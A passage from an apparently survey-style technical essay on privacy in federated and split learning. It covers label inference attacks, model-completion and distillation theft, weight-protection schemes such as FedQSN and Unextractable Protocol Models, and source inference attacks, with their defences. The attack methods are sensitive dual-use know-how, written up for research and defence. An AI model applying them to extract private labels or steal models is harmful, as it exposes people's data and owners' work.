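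One is the length of $g$. If the model gives every user a 5% chance of buying, $p - y$ is $-0.95$ for a user who bought and $0.05$ for one who didn't. Li and colleagues found that $\partial z/\partial H$ has about the same length in both groups, so in this example the buyers' gradients are about 19 times as long. They tested this on Criteo, a public set of advertising records, by measuring AUC, which here is the chance that a random positive record has a longer gradient than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC stayed above 0.9 at every point they checked in the first 500 training steps.

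The direction of $g$ also reveals the label. The factor $p - y$ is negative for buyers and positive for everyone else, while $\partial z/\partial H$ points in broadly the same direction for all users, so buyers' gradients point roughly opposite to everyone else's. The platform only needs to know that buyers are the minority to tell which group is which, and Li and colleagues note that conversion rates (the share of users who go on to buy) rarely exceed 30%. When they gave the attacker one buyer's gradient for comparison, the attacker separated the groups perfectly at the steps they checked.

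Both tricks work only with two classes. *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (2022) handles more by grouping similar gradients with a standard clustering algorithm. One labelled example per class is enough to match each group to its label, and Liu and Lyu report close to 100% accuracy on six datasets. The attack also works on U-shaped split learning, where a curious server carries it out. Keeping the labels at the hospital therefore doesn't protect them unless the hospital also protects the gradients it sends back.

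### Completing the model or imitating the label holder

Hiding the gradients wouldn't be enough to protect the labels either, because training also improves the platform's own half of the network. The trained half turns a user's viewing history into numbers that predict purchases well. Fu and colleagues (2022) exploited this with an attack called model completion, which Tan, Zhang and colleagues describe in *VMask* (2025) as the most powerful label attack on vertical systems. The platform attaches a small new network to the end of its trained half and trains the combination on the few customers whose labels it knows. It can then predict the label of any customer, including new ones.

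The attacker may need very few labels. *LADSG* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) cites an example with 0.08% of the training labels. In an active version of the attack, the platform raises its own learning rate or alters its optimiser so that the top network relies more on the platform's output.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2021), in *ExPLoit*, pointed out that even a few labels can be hard to get. People can label a photograph of a dog, but nobody can tell from a user's attributes whether that user bought the product. Their attack needs no labelled examples. The attacker saves the outputs it sent and the gradients $g_i$ it got back, then replays the training with a made-up top network and made-up labels $y_i'$ in place of the shop's. It adjusts both to minimise

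$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_i' - g_i \rVert \;+\; \lambda_1\,\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{CE}(y_i', p_i')]}{\mathrm{H}(\pi)} \;+\; \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi')$$

The first term makes the replayed gradients $g_i'$ match the real ones. The second is the cross-entropy between the made-up labels and the made-up network's predictions $p_i'$, scaled by the entropy of the class proportions $\pi$. This term pushes each label towards a single class and makes the predictions agree with the label. The third keeps the proportions $\pi'$ among the made-up labels close to the real proportions, which the attacker must know.

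On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ExPLoit recovered 99.96% of the labels. Model completion recovered 61.3%, and UnSplit, which only matches gradients, did little better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ExPLoit recovered 94.4%, but only 65.7% when the label holder kept more of the network. These figures measure how well the attack groups records, so the attacker still has to work out which label belongs to each group. This is easy when the groups differ in size, as when 10% of users buy, and harder when ten classes are the same size.

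Kariyappa and Qureshi also tried adding noise to the gradients. On handwritten digits, this lowered the attack's accuracy by 77% and the model's by only 4%. On CIFAR-10, noise that lowered the attack's accuracy by a similar amount lowered the model's by 38%. Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues (2023) got better results in *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning*, using tables of census, banking and advertising data. In their attack, the server knew the clients' part of the model and tried every combination of private features and label until one reproduced the gradient, which recovered the labels perfectly. A small amount of noise stopped this and lowered the model's AUC by only 0.01. How much noise harms the model therefore depends heavily on the task.

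### Label enumeration

In 2026, Jiang and colleagues published an attack that needs neither labelled examples nor the class proportions. It assumes that the attacker's own data already fall into groups that match the labels.

1. The attacker sorts its records into as many clusters as there are classes.
2. It lists every way of assigning labels to clusters. With two classes there are two, for instance "cluster 1 is malignant" and "cluster 1 is benign".
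3. It trains a copy of its model for one round under each assignment.
4. It compares each copy's gradient with the one from the real first round of joint training, and keeps the assignment whose gradient points in the most similar direction.
5. It finishes training that copy and uses it to predict labels.

In one test on breast cancer records, with a trainable top network, the right assignment had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the real gradient, and the wrong one had $-0.70$. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and $-1$ means the opposite. Ten classes would require 3,628,800 copies, so Jiang and colleagues handle the classes in pairs, which reduces the number of copies to 190 and the running time to about 82 minutes.

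The attack got 92% to 97% of the breast cancer labels right. On handwritten digits, which have ten classes, it got 94% right when the active party only added up scores and 83% when that party had a trainable top network. Adding noise to the gradients hurt the joint model before there was enough noise to stop the attack.

Some of the other results are weaker than they look. On loan records, the attack reached at most 94% accuracy, but non-defaulters outnumber defaulters by about ten to one, so guessing that nobody defaults would be right about 91% of the time. Jiang and colleagues report large gains over model completion, but they gave model completion no labelled examples, so it could only guess. If the top network is trainable, the attack also requires its initial weights to be positive. The attack depends on good clusters too, and its accuracy fell to 51% when the attacker held only one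 of the ten loan features. This fits the argument of *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) that many label attacks rely on features that already resemble the labels.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the active party shuffle the class names before training and translate the predictions back afterwards, which adds little overhead. The attacker can still group the examples by class but can't tell which class each group represents. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, this defence fails if the attacker knows a few labels or if the classes differ in size, as they do for purchases and defaults.

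### Two defences from 2025

VMask, by Tan and colleagues, defends against model completion by ensuring that the platform never holds its half of the network in full. It splits each weight in some layers into two random-looking numbers, called shares, and gives one to the platform and one to the shop. The shares add up to the true weight in the same wrap-round arithmetic as the masks in secure aggregation. The two parties train these layers together by computing on their shares.

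Doing this for every layer would be slow, so the shop chooses which ones to mask. It trains its own copy of the platform's network on a small extra dataset, typically 1% to 5% of the size of the platform's dataset. After each pass through the data, it attacks this copy and masks more layers until the attack's accuracy falls below a set limit.

Tan and colleagues tested five types of network, and average accuracy dropped by no more than 0.34 percentage points on any of them. In one image test on CIFAR-10, masking reduced the attack's accuracy from 74% to 15%. They compare this with what an attacker could achieve starting from a random network and the same few labels, which no defence can prevent. With VMask, the attack's accuracy came close to this baseline on most networks but stayed about 8 points above it on DistilBERT, a language model. DistilBERT took 1.8 times as long to run with the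 defence, while one image network took 319 seconds per pass instead of 14. Tan and colleagues leave attacks on the gradients to other defences.

LADSG, by Yan and colleagues, addresses both routes. The active party replaces each gradient with a random one that has similar statistics. It also trains on softened labels, which give most of the probability to one class and divide the rest among a few plausible alternatives. It discards unusually large gradients, which may come from a party manipulating its training.

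Without a defence, the attacks in the tests succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. LADSG reduced this to 27% on CIFAR-10 and lowered model accuracy by less than 5% across the six datasets. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time, so the attacker still learned something. Most of the reduction came from replacing the gradients, which brought the figure down to 29% by itself. Neither defence is guaranteed to stop attacks that its designers didn't try.

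### Label differential privacy

Differential privacy does offer such a guarantee, and the shop can get it by randomising the labels before training starts. Everything the shop then computes from them, including the gradient for each user, reveals no more about the true labels than the randomised ones do. Li and colleagues argued that differential privacy doesn't suit split learning because it hides one record's contribution to a total, whereas the platform receives a separate gradient for each user and knows who that user is. This is a fair objection to noise that protects totals, but not to randomised labels.

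Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition with one change: the two datasets differ only in the label of one example. The guarantee therefore treats the inputs as public and doesn't protect them at all. The simplest way to achieve it is randomised response, which survey researchers invented so that people could answer embarrassing questions. The owner keeps the true label with probability

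$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other $K - 1$ labels at random. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is $2.718 / 3.718$, or about 0.73. A buyer therefore appears as a buyer 73% of the time, and a non-buyer appears as a buyer 27% of the time. The ratio of the two is $e^{1}$, which is exactly what the definition allows.

| $\varepsilon$ | Labels kept, 2 classes | Labels kept, 10 classes |
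|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 15% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 98% | 86% |

A model can still learn from these labels because the errors follow a known pattern. If 5% of users really bought, about 29.2% will appear as buyers. Anyone who knows the flipping rate of 26.9% can recover the true share:

$$\frac{0.292 - 0.269}{1 - 2 \times 0.269} \approx 0.05$$

Nobody can do the same for a single user.

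With many classes, randomised response makes most labels wrong, as the last column of the table shows. Ghazi and colleagues reduce this error by using prior knowledge about each example. If a public model is 90% sure that a photo shows either a cat or a dog, the owner can apply randomised response to those two classes only. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the true label is kept with probability $0.9 \times 0.73$, or about 66%, instead of 23%. If there is no public model, they train one on a first batch of randomised labels and use its predictions for the next batch.

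They report accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 20% higher than with the usual method, which protects inputs as well as labels, but warn that the two kinds of $\varepsilon$ aren't directly comparable. *RPWithPrior* (2026) extended label differential privacy to numerical labels, such as the amount a customer spent, by restricting the random answers to a well-chosen interval.

In Ghazi and colleagues' method, whoever trains on the noisy labels gets the whole model. Kariyappa and Qureshi object that the label owner may want to keep joint control of it. Qiu and colleagues instead flipped labels within split learning, where a flipping rate of 10% corresponds to $\varepsilon = 2.2$. Label differential privacy can greatly reduce accuracy when there are many classes. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, it reduced how often one network's top five guesses on CIFAR-100 included the true class from 85% to 29%.

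### Could the attacker have predicted the labels anyway?

The joint model is meant to predict who will buy. If the platform could do this well from its own features, hiding the labels may seem pointless, and the platform may have learned nothing from the shop even if its attack gets 90% of the labels right.

*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) measures the attack advantage, which is the share of labels the best attacker guesses correctly after seeing the protected labels, minus the share it would have guessed correctly from the features alone. If the features fully determine the labels, the advantage is zero however the owner releases the labels.

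An average can hide a lot, though. Suppose 5% of users buy and the features say nothing about which ones. The platform is right 95% of the time if it guesses that nobody bought. Now the shop releases labels randomised with $\varepsilon = 1$. For a user who appears as a buyer, the probability of a real purchase rises to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.73}{0.05 \times 0.73 + 0.95 \times 0.27} \approx 0.125$$

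The best guess is still "no", so the advantage is zero, even though the platform now considers this user two and a half times as likely as before to have bought. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore also use a ratio-based measure, which detects such changes.

They used both measures to compare randomised response with releasing only the share of buyers in each group of users, a method that advertising systems from Google and Apple have used. The attacker's average advantage shrinks as the groups grow, but if everybody in a group bought, the released share still reveals that each member did. In their experiments, randomised response gave an equal or better trade-off between privacy and accuracy at all or most privacy levels.

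The objection is strongest against attacks that predict labels from features. Much of the label enumeration attack's success on loan records could have come from knowing that few people default. Many of the other tests use photographs or handwritten digits, which anyone can label by looking at them. The objection is weak against attacks that read labels directly from the gradient. In the earlier example, the model gave the borrower a 9% chance of defaulting, but the sign of the gradient showed that they had defaulted. Even a good model would have predicted the wrong label for this person, so the attacker could only have learned the true one from training.

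Kalemaj and colleagues test for this kind of leakage in a finished model. For each record, they show an attacker either the label used in training or a plausible one generated by another model, such as an earlier version of the model being tested. The attacker has to say which it is. The generated labels follow the same overall pattern as the real ones, so an attacker who knows only that few people buy is right half the time. A higher success rate suggests that the model has memorised individual labels, but it could also mean that the generated labels are unrealistic, which would make the leak look worse than it is.

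A shop may also want to stop the platform from learning the general pattern, since a platform that can predict purchases on its own no longer needs the shop. Label differential privacy limits the effect of any one label but lets the model learn from all of them together, so it isn't meant to hide the general pattern. In Tan and colleagues' test on a tabular version of the handwritten digits, model completion reached 83% accuracy with label differential privacy and 81% with no defence. Masking part of the platform's network reduced the accuracy to 43%.

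## The view that the model is property and must be hidden from participants

A shop that wants to stop a platform from predicting purchases on its own is protecting what the model has learned, not just individual labels. Companies that build models want to protect the whole network. *Enhancing Model Privacy in Federated Learning with Random Masking and Quantization* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an internet company that has spent heavily on a language model and wants to improve it with data from several hospitals. In ordinary federated learning, any hospital could keep the full weights it receives each round and run the model for free or pass it to a competitor. The company would have given away its main product, even if no patient data leaked.

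*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) argues that a jointly trained model has to be excludable, even from the people who trained it. Economists call a good excludable if its owner can deny it to people who don't pay. The paper comes from Pluralis Research, which wants large groups of volunteers to train models together on their own computers. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so the volunteers would need some way to earn the money back. They could charge for use of the model and share the income. But if each volunteer can copy the finished model, any of them can run it privately or undercut the group's price, and there will soon be little income to share.

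Some owners may not want to train together at all. In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) note that many organisations treat their trained models as "proprietary strategic assets". They propose that such owners collaborate only when answering a query, by combining their models' predictions under encryption, so that nobody hands over weights.

### What "model details" covers

The parts of the third item on the 2018 list differ in value. The weights hold the result of training, so they are usually the most expensive part to reproduce. A description of the architecture may fit on a page, and for many language models it is already public. Knowing the loss function and the training settings, such as the step size and the number of passes through the data, would mainly save a competitor some experimenting.

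People who want to protect the model disagree most about the architecture. Vepakomma and colleagues wanted to hide it along with the weights, so that neither the server nor the client could see how the other's part of the network was built. Long and colleagues were willing to publish the architecture, the training settings and even the data, because someone who had all of these would still have to do the full training run. They hid only the complete set of weights.

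| Method | Architecture | Weights | Loss function and training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | Clients see it | Clients see all of them | Clients need them to train |
| Split learning, as its inventors intended | Each side hides its own layers | Each side hides its own layers | The server computes the loss |
| Stand-in model (FedQSN) | Clients see it | Clients get a damaged copy | Clients need them to train |
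| Exchange of predictions (FedMD) | Each client hides its own | Each client hides its own | Each client can choose its own |
| Unextractable Protocol Models | Public | Each participant sees one stage | Public |

An outsider who intercepts messages could also steal the weights. *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (Maity and Chakrabarti, 2025) measures protection by the average squared distance between a client's weights and the eavesdropper's estimate of them. If the client sends its whole model after each round, the protection is zero. If it sends only the change, some protection remains even when the eavesdropper intercepts every upload, because the eavesdropper doesn't know the starting weights. This assumes that the eavesdropper can't also intercept the model the server sends out. Encrypting the connection is the obvious way to protect messages in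 both directions, but it doesn't stop a client from keeping the model it receives.

### Giving clients a stand-in

Xu and colleagues' method, FedQSN, gives the hospitals a deliberately damaged copy of the model. The copy has to be good enough to produce useful updates but too poor to be worth stealing. In a typical setup it works like this:

1. Before training, the company picks a random 10% of the columns in each large weight matrix and sets them to zero. It hides these columns from every hospital for the whole of training, so the hospitals can't recover them by comparing copies.
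2. In each round it removes another random 10% of columns for each hospital, choosing a different set each time. It scales up the remaining columns so that the layer's outputs keep roughly the same size.
3. It rounds the remaining weights to a few bits each, which is called quantisation, and sends the result.
4. Each hospital trains this stand-in on its own records and sends back the change in the weights. The company can use secure aggregation here.
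5. The company applies the combined change to its own copy. After the last round it puts back the original columns that it removed in step 1.

With both masks at 10%, a hospital receives about 81% of the columns in any one round. The rounding works on blocks of weights. If $X$ is a block and $\omega$ is the number of bits, the company sends

$$\hat{X} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{2^{\omega-1}-1}{\max|X|}\,X\right)$$

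Suppose a block contains the weights 0.8, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. With two bits, the company divides each by 0.8 and rounds to get 1, 0, 1 and 0, which the hospital turns back into 0.8, 0, 0.8 and 0. With four bits, the hospital gets 0.8, −0.34, 0.46 and 0.11, which is much closer to the original weights.

Xu and colleagues judge the protection by the gap between the company's final model and the best stand-in a client ever held. The table shows this gap for GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, on the task of writing restaurant descriptions. The scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text out of 100. Ordinary federated learning scored 56.4.

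| Bits per weight | Company's model | Clients' stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 24.7 |
| 3 | 54.2 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 55.0 | 48.2 |

More rounding makes the stand-in less useful to a thief but also makes the updates worse. On average across four datasets, the company's model scored 33.9, compared with 35.0 for ordinary federated learning, and the stand-in scored 25.2. The gap was similar or larger with bigger models, up to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

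Two earlier methods also used stand-ins. FedSP (2023) requires the company to have labelled data that resembles the hospitals', which it usually won't have. FedSP's final model averaged only 26.4. FedLPP (2024) gives clients most of the model and hides only the exact values of a small add-on called an adapter. Its final model scored 34.6, slightly above FedQSN's, but its stand-in scored 32.5, so a client could keep a model nearly as good as the final one. The cosine similarity between the stand-in's weights and the real ones was 0.995 for FedLPP and 0.805 for FedQSN.

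These figures are only a rough guide to how well FedQSN protects a model. Xu and colleagues report stand-in scores of both 24.7 and 46.4 for what they describe as the same settings, and the second would leave a client with a fairly good model. They also don't account for a client that tries to repair its copy. The second mask changes every round, so a hospital that saves two stand-ins will be missing only about 1% of the columns that the first mask left in, and it could then continue training on its own records. FedQSN probably makes stealing the model less attractive, but it doesn't offer the kind of guarantee that differential privacy gives for data.

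### Exchanging predictions between different models

Sometimes each hospital has its own model and wants to hide it from the others. The hospitals couldn't average their weights anyway, because their networks have different shapes. Li and Wang (2019), in *FedMD*, proposed that participants exchange predictions instead. They intended this for medical institutions and sellers of AI services that might refuse to share their designs because of privacy and intellectual property.

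The method relies on distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. It also needs a public dataset that everyone can use. Each hospital first trains its model on the public data and then on its own patients. After that, every round has the same steps:

1. Each hospital runs its model on some of the public examples and sends the scores for each class to a server.
2. The server averages the scores and sends the averages back.
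3. Each hospital trains its model to produce the average scores on those examples.
4. Each hospital trains for a little longer on its own patients.

For a public scan with two possible diagnoses, the models of hospitals A, B and C might give scores of $(2.0, 0.5)$, $(1.0, 1.5)$ and $(3.0, 1.0)$. The average is $(2.0, 1.0)$, so B, whose model preferred the second diagnosis, trains its model towards the first. B benefits from what A and C have learned from their patients without seeing their patient data or models.

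Li and Wang tested this with ten participants whose image networks differed in the number and width of their layers. In one test, the public data were handwritten digits and each participant had three private examples of each of six letters. Collaboration raised accuracy by 20% on average compared with training alone, and most models were only a few percent less accurate than if they had been trained on everyone's private data.

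The same idea works for language models. In *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026), participants share their predictions for the next token after each of a set of public prompts. Their models can have different architectures as long as they use the same tokenizer. The size of the upload depends on the vocabulary size and the number of prompts, so larger models don't require larger uploads. With GPT-2's vocabulary and 2,048 prompts, each participant uploads about 98 megabytes per round.

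Some distillation methods still expose the models. *TallyTrain* (2026) mentions a 2020 method in which clients send their full models to the server, which distils them into one. In *CRAD* (2026), clients with different architectures send each other their weights and a label identifying the architecture, and each client rebuilds the others' models locally. This suits hospitals that use different hardware, unless they regard their models as trade secrets.

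### Weights that stop fitting together

Neither approach suits Long and colleagues' volunteers, who want to train one very large model that none of them could run alone. The model is split into a chain of stages, each a few consecutive layers, and each participant runs one stage and passes its outputs to the next. This resembles split learning with many cuts. Nobody holds the whole model at any moment, but a participant who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names could eventually collect every stage.

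Long and colleagues' solution is to keep changing the stages so that pieces from different times don't fit together. Suppose the first stage ends by multiplying its numbers by a matrix $V$, and the second begins by multiplying the result by a matrix $U$. Choose any invertible matrix $T$. Since $TT^{-1}$ is the identity, which changes nothing,

$$VU = V\,(T\,T^{-1})\,U = (VT)\,(T^{-1}U)$$

The holder of the first stage generates a random $T$ and shares it with the holder of the second. The first replaces $V$ with $VT$, the second replaces $U$ with $T^{-1}U$, and both delete $T$.

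Here is an example with 2-by-2 matrices:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad U = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix},\quad T = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad T^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If the numbers reaching $V$ are $(1, 1)$, the first stage outputs $(1, 3)$ and the second turns this into $(10, 3)$. After the change, the matrices are

$$VT = \begin{pmatrix}-2&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{-1}U = \begin{pmatrix}-3&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

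The first stage now outputs $(-3, 1)$, and the second still turns this into $(10, 3)$. Both pieces have changed, but the model as a whole behaves as before. However, someone who saved the old $V$ and later obtains the new $T^{-1}U$ will feed $(1, 3)$ into the second stage and get $(0, -1)$ instead of $(10, 3)$.

A thief who knew $T$ could correct for this. Participants learn the latest $T$ at their own boundary, so they could match pieces that are one change apart. After two changes, $T_1$ and then $T_2$, the thief needs the product $T_1T_2$, and knowing $T_2$ isn't enough. Newcomers therefore have to wait for two changes before they get a stage.

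In a real model, these matrices have thousands of rows. Long and colleagues mostly use random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, because other matrices magnify rounding errors as the changes accumulate. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, have connections that carry numbers past each layer unchanged. Adding the matrices to these connections makes every stage depend on the changes at both its ends, so a matching set is harder to assemble.

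The overhead was small in Long and colleagues' tests. With a change every 30 seconds, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took about 3% longer to answer queries and used 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more graphics memory. After 10,000 changes, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen by less than 0.01 at 32-bit precision. At lower precision, errors eventually made the model unusable unless each participant kept a high-precision copy of its own stage and applied the changes to that. A change every 100 steps made training take 1.6% longer and left the results of three GPT-2 models essentially the same. The changes restrict the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps a running average of squared gradients, which participants can't convert after a change because squaring loses the signs, so they used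 a newer optimiser, Muon.

Long and colleagues also considered a thief who collects a full set of mismatched pieces and tries to repair them by further training. They measure the protection by the ratio

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{\text{computation needed to obtain an equivalent model}}{\text{computation needed to train the original}}$$

A ratio near zero means that participants can take the model with almost no further training, and a ratio of one means that stealing it saves no training at all. When Long and colleagues joined mismatched pieces of the Llama model, its perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as a network with random weights. Reducing it to 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch, and reducing it to 17 took about 80%. The stolen pieces therefore saved some training, but less when the goal was a better model. Long and colleagues think that even a ratio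 of 0.1 would put theft of a very large model beyond most attackers.

A cleverer attack could avoid most of this work. If the same inputs pass through the model before and after the changes, the outputs at a boundary differ only by the missing product of matrices, and a thief who sees both can solve for it. In the 2-by-2 example, two different inputs are enough. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the network handles a huge amount of data and sends it along random routes. That seems reasonable during training, when the weights are also changing, but less so once the model is in use. A participant could pose as a customer and repeatedly send the same long prompt until it passed through their own machine both before and after the changes. Long and colleagues suggest checking for unusual outputs from participants, but the protocol might also need to detect repeated prompts.

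The tests simulated the whole network on single machines, and the security argument assumes that most participants are honest. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them for dangerous behaviour or shut the model down by seizing them.

### Copying a model through its answers

All three methods face the objection that a thief doesn't need the weights. Anyone who can collect enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate them, which is again distillation, but without the owner's consent.

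Exchanging predictions makes a model especially easy to copy, because every participant supplies the necessary answers in every round. *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested an honest-but-curious server that knows neither the hospital's architecture nor anything about its private data. The server trains its own network to reproduce the hospital's scores on the public examples. Its target is an average of those scores over the last four rounds, with later rounds weighted slightly more, which works better than the last round alone.

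In a test on handwritten digits, the victim's model was 83.4% accurate on the private task and the copy 83.8%. On photographs of house numbers, a two-layer network also matched an eight-layer one, with both about 75% accurate. Replacing the public images of house numbers with ordinary photographs cut the copy's accuracy from 71% to 54%, but the victim's accuracy fell too, so using public data unrelated to the private task didn't help the victim.

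Wan and colleagues' defence adds noise to the score, chosen to disrupt the copier's training as much as possible. It did better than the other defences they tried, but it also made the victim's model less accurate. On house numbers, reducing the copy's accuracy to about 61% lowered the victim's by 12 percentage points, to about 59%, so the copy was still as good as the original. Secure aggregation might be a better defence, since the server needs only the average of the scores, although anyone who sees the average can still train on it.

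Outsiders can do the same to a model whose owner sells access to it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory about Chinese companies copying American models in this way. The agencies named six companies and said that the practice had made the companies' development much faster and cheaper.

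Owners can reply that they still have some control over answers after losing control of leaked weights. They can charge for each query, limit the number of queries and block suspicious accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had led to copiers collecting 90% to 99% less data. This is the company's own estimate, and copiers may adapt. A copier also needs a capable model to start from and computing power to train it, whereas stolen weights work immediately. Long and colleagues treat copying through answers as a separate problem, because a participant in training sees far more than a customer does.

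I find this reply convincing as a reason not to hand out the weights, but it weakens the case for elaborate protection. A thief will choose the cheapest route, so if imitation costs a tenth as much as training from scratch, it matters little that repairing stolen pieces costs 60% as much. Nobody has measured both costs on the same model. Volunteers would also find it harder than a company to police imitation, because they would need someone to monitor customers' accounts, and whoever ran the last stage would see the model's predictions without an account.

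## The view that who contributed is itself the secret

Some researchers worry more about who contributed to joint training than about the inputs, labels and weights they contributed. If several lenders train a model only on borrowers who defaulted, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person defaulted, even if the record itself never leaks. A cancer clinic's patient list is sensitive for the same reason. Companies may also want to hide which of them supplied a record, because a rival could use that information to identify their customers.

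This view covers three different secrets:

- participation, or whether a party took part in training at all;
- membership, or whether a particular person's record was in the training data;
- source, or which party supplied that record.

Participation, membership and source can leak separately. If hospitals A, B and C have announced that they are working together, participation is public, but membership and source may still be private. *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why source matters with the example of hospitals that jointly train a model to diagnose COVID-19. Membership reveals only that somebody had a test, while source also reveals where, and people who went to a hospital in a high-risk region may face discrimination.

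Whether someone takes part can be sensitive too, and so can the level of privacy they ask for. In *Dancing in the Dark*, Fung, Grant and colleagues (2018) imagine a model that uses people's criminal history. If one participant asks for strong privacy protection and everyone else accepts weak protection, that participant looks suspicious even if their data stay hidden.

### Tracing a record to its hospital

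Membership inference tests whether a record was in the training data, and source inference then tries to identify which hospital contributed it. The server starts with a record it already knows was in the training data. In basic federated learning, it also receives an updated model from each hospital, so it can compute each model's loss on the record. It picks the hospital whose model has the lowest loss, because models usually fit the records they were trained on better than other records.

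Hu and colleagues justify this rule with a theorem that rests on three assumptions:

- Each record belongs to exactly one client, and where one record came from says nothing about where another did.
- Before looking at the models, the server considers each of the $K$ clients equally likely to own the record, so $\lambda = 1/K$.
- Training produces weights $\theta$ with a probability proportional to $e^{-L(\theta)/\gamma}$, where $L(\theta)$ is the total loss on the client's records and $\gamma$ sets how random training is.

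The probability that client $k$ owns record $z$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell_k(z) - \ell(\theta_k, z)}{\gamma} + \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\ell(\theta_k, z)$ is the loss of the client's model on the record, and $\bar\ell_k(z)$ is the typical loss of a model trained without that record. The expectation is over what the server doesn't know about the other records.

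The server has no such model for each hospital, so Hu and colleagues interpret $\bar\ell_k(z)$ as the average loss of the other clients' models. Suppose the record is a chest scan with a known diagnosis, and $\gamma$ is 1. With three hospitals, $\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$ is $\ln 0.5$, or about $-0.69$.

| Hospital | Probability its model gives the right diagnosis | Loss | Average loss of the other two | Estimated chance it owns the scan |
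|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| B | 90% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 55% |
| C | 33% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 22% |

For B, the estimate is $\sigma(1.0 - 0.1 - 0.69)$, or about 55%. (The three estimates add up to slightly more than 100% because each is a separate approximation.) If $\gamma$ were 0.25, B's estimate would be 95%. The server can choose without $\gamma$, because the hospital with the lowest loss ranks first whatever the value of $\gamma$.

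In the strict formula, $\bar\ell_k(z)$ describes a model trained on hospital $k$'s own remaining records. Using the other hospitals' models as a substitute can make the attack name the wrong hospital when the hospitals differ. If B specialises in this patient's disease, its model might have a low loss on the scan even if the patient had never been there. The attack would then name B because the scan resembles B's scans, even if the patient had gone to A.

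In *Source Inference Attacks*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the rule with ten clients, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They varied how much the clients' data differed and how many passes each client made through its data per round. The table gives the percentage of records that the server traced to the correct client.

| Dataset and passes per round | Nearly identical data | Moderately different | Very different |
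|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), 1 pass | 16.6 | 26.3 | 56.8 |
| Photographs, 10 passes | 51.1 | 55.8 | 62.5 |
| Handwritten digits, 1 pass | 12.1 | 23.7 | 58.4 |
| Handwritten digits, 10 passes | 13.5 | 22.1 | 42.3 |
| Shopping records, 1 pass | 15.6 | 31.4 | 67.1 |
| Shopping records, 10 passes | 28.2 | 34.8 | 66.2 |

The 51.1% for photographs is better evidence of a leak than the figures in the last column, though those are the highest. The clients' data were nearly identical in the 51.1% test, so the server had little to use except what each model had memorized. In the last column's test, a client might hold photographs of little but deer, and a server that knew this could trace a deer photograph without looking at any model. Comparing those results with a 10% guess therefore exaggerates what the models reveal. Hu and colleagues found that the attack works best when local models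 overfit, meaning that they do much better on their own training data than on new data. On handwritten digits the models hardly overfit, and the attack did little better than guessing unless the clients' data differed.

All these figures come from the most successful of 20 rounds, and someone running a real server wouldn't know which round that was. The networks were also small, and Hu and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder with thousands of clients.

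Withholding the weights doesn't prevent the server from tracing records to clients. When clients sent only predictions on public examples, as in FedMD, the server trained an imitation of each client's model, used the imitation's loss instead, and still traced up to 47% of records. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) describes another attack for graph data, such as networks of linked people. An eavesdropper reconstructs the features of each client's data from that client's gradients, then assigns a record to the client whose reconstructed features are most similar to the record's.

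Secure aggregation blocks the attack in its basic form, since the server no longer has separate models to compare. Hu and colleagues consider the attack impractical for another client, which sees only the shared model. In a small group, though, a client can narrow down the source by elimination. If hospitals A, B and C train together, and C knows that a record was in the training data and isn't its own, C knows the record came from A or B.

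Clients whose models overfit to unusual local data are easier to identify than others, and *FinP* (2025) treats this unequal risk as a question of fairness.

### Matching records without revealing the matches

In vertical training, membership leaks before the first round, because private set intersection tells both sides which people they have in common.

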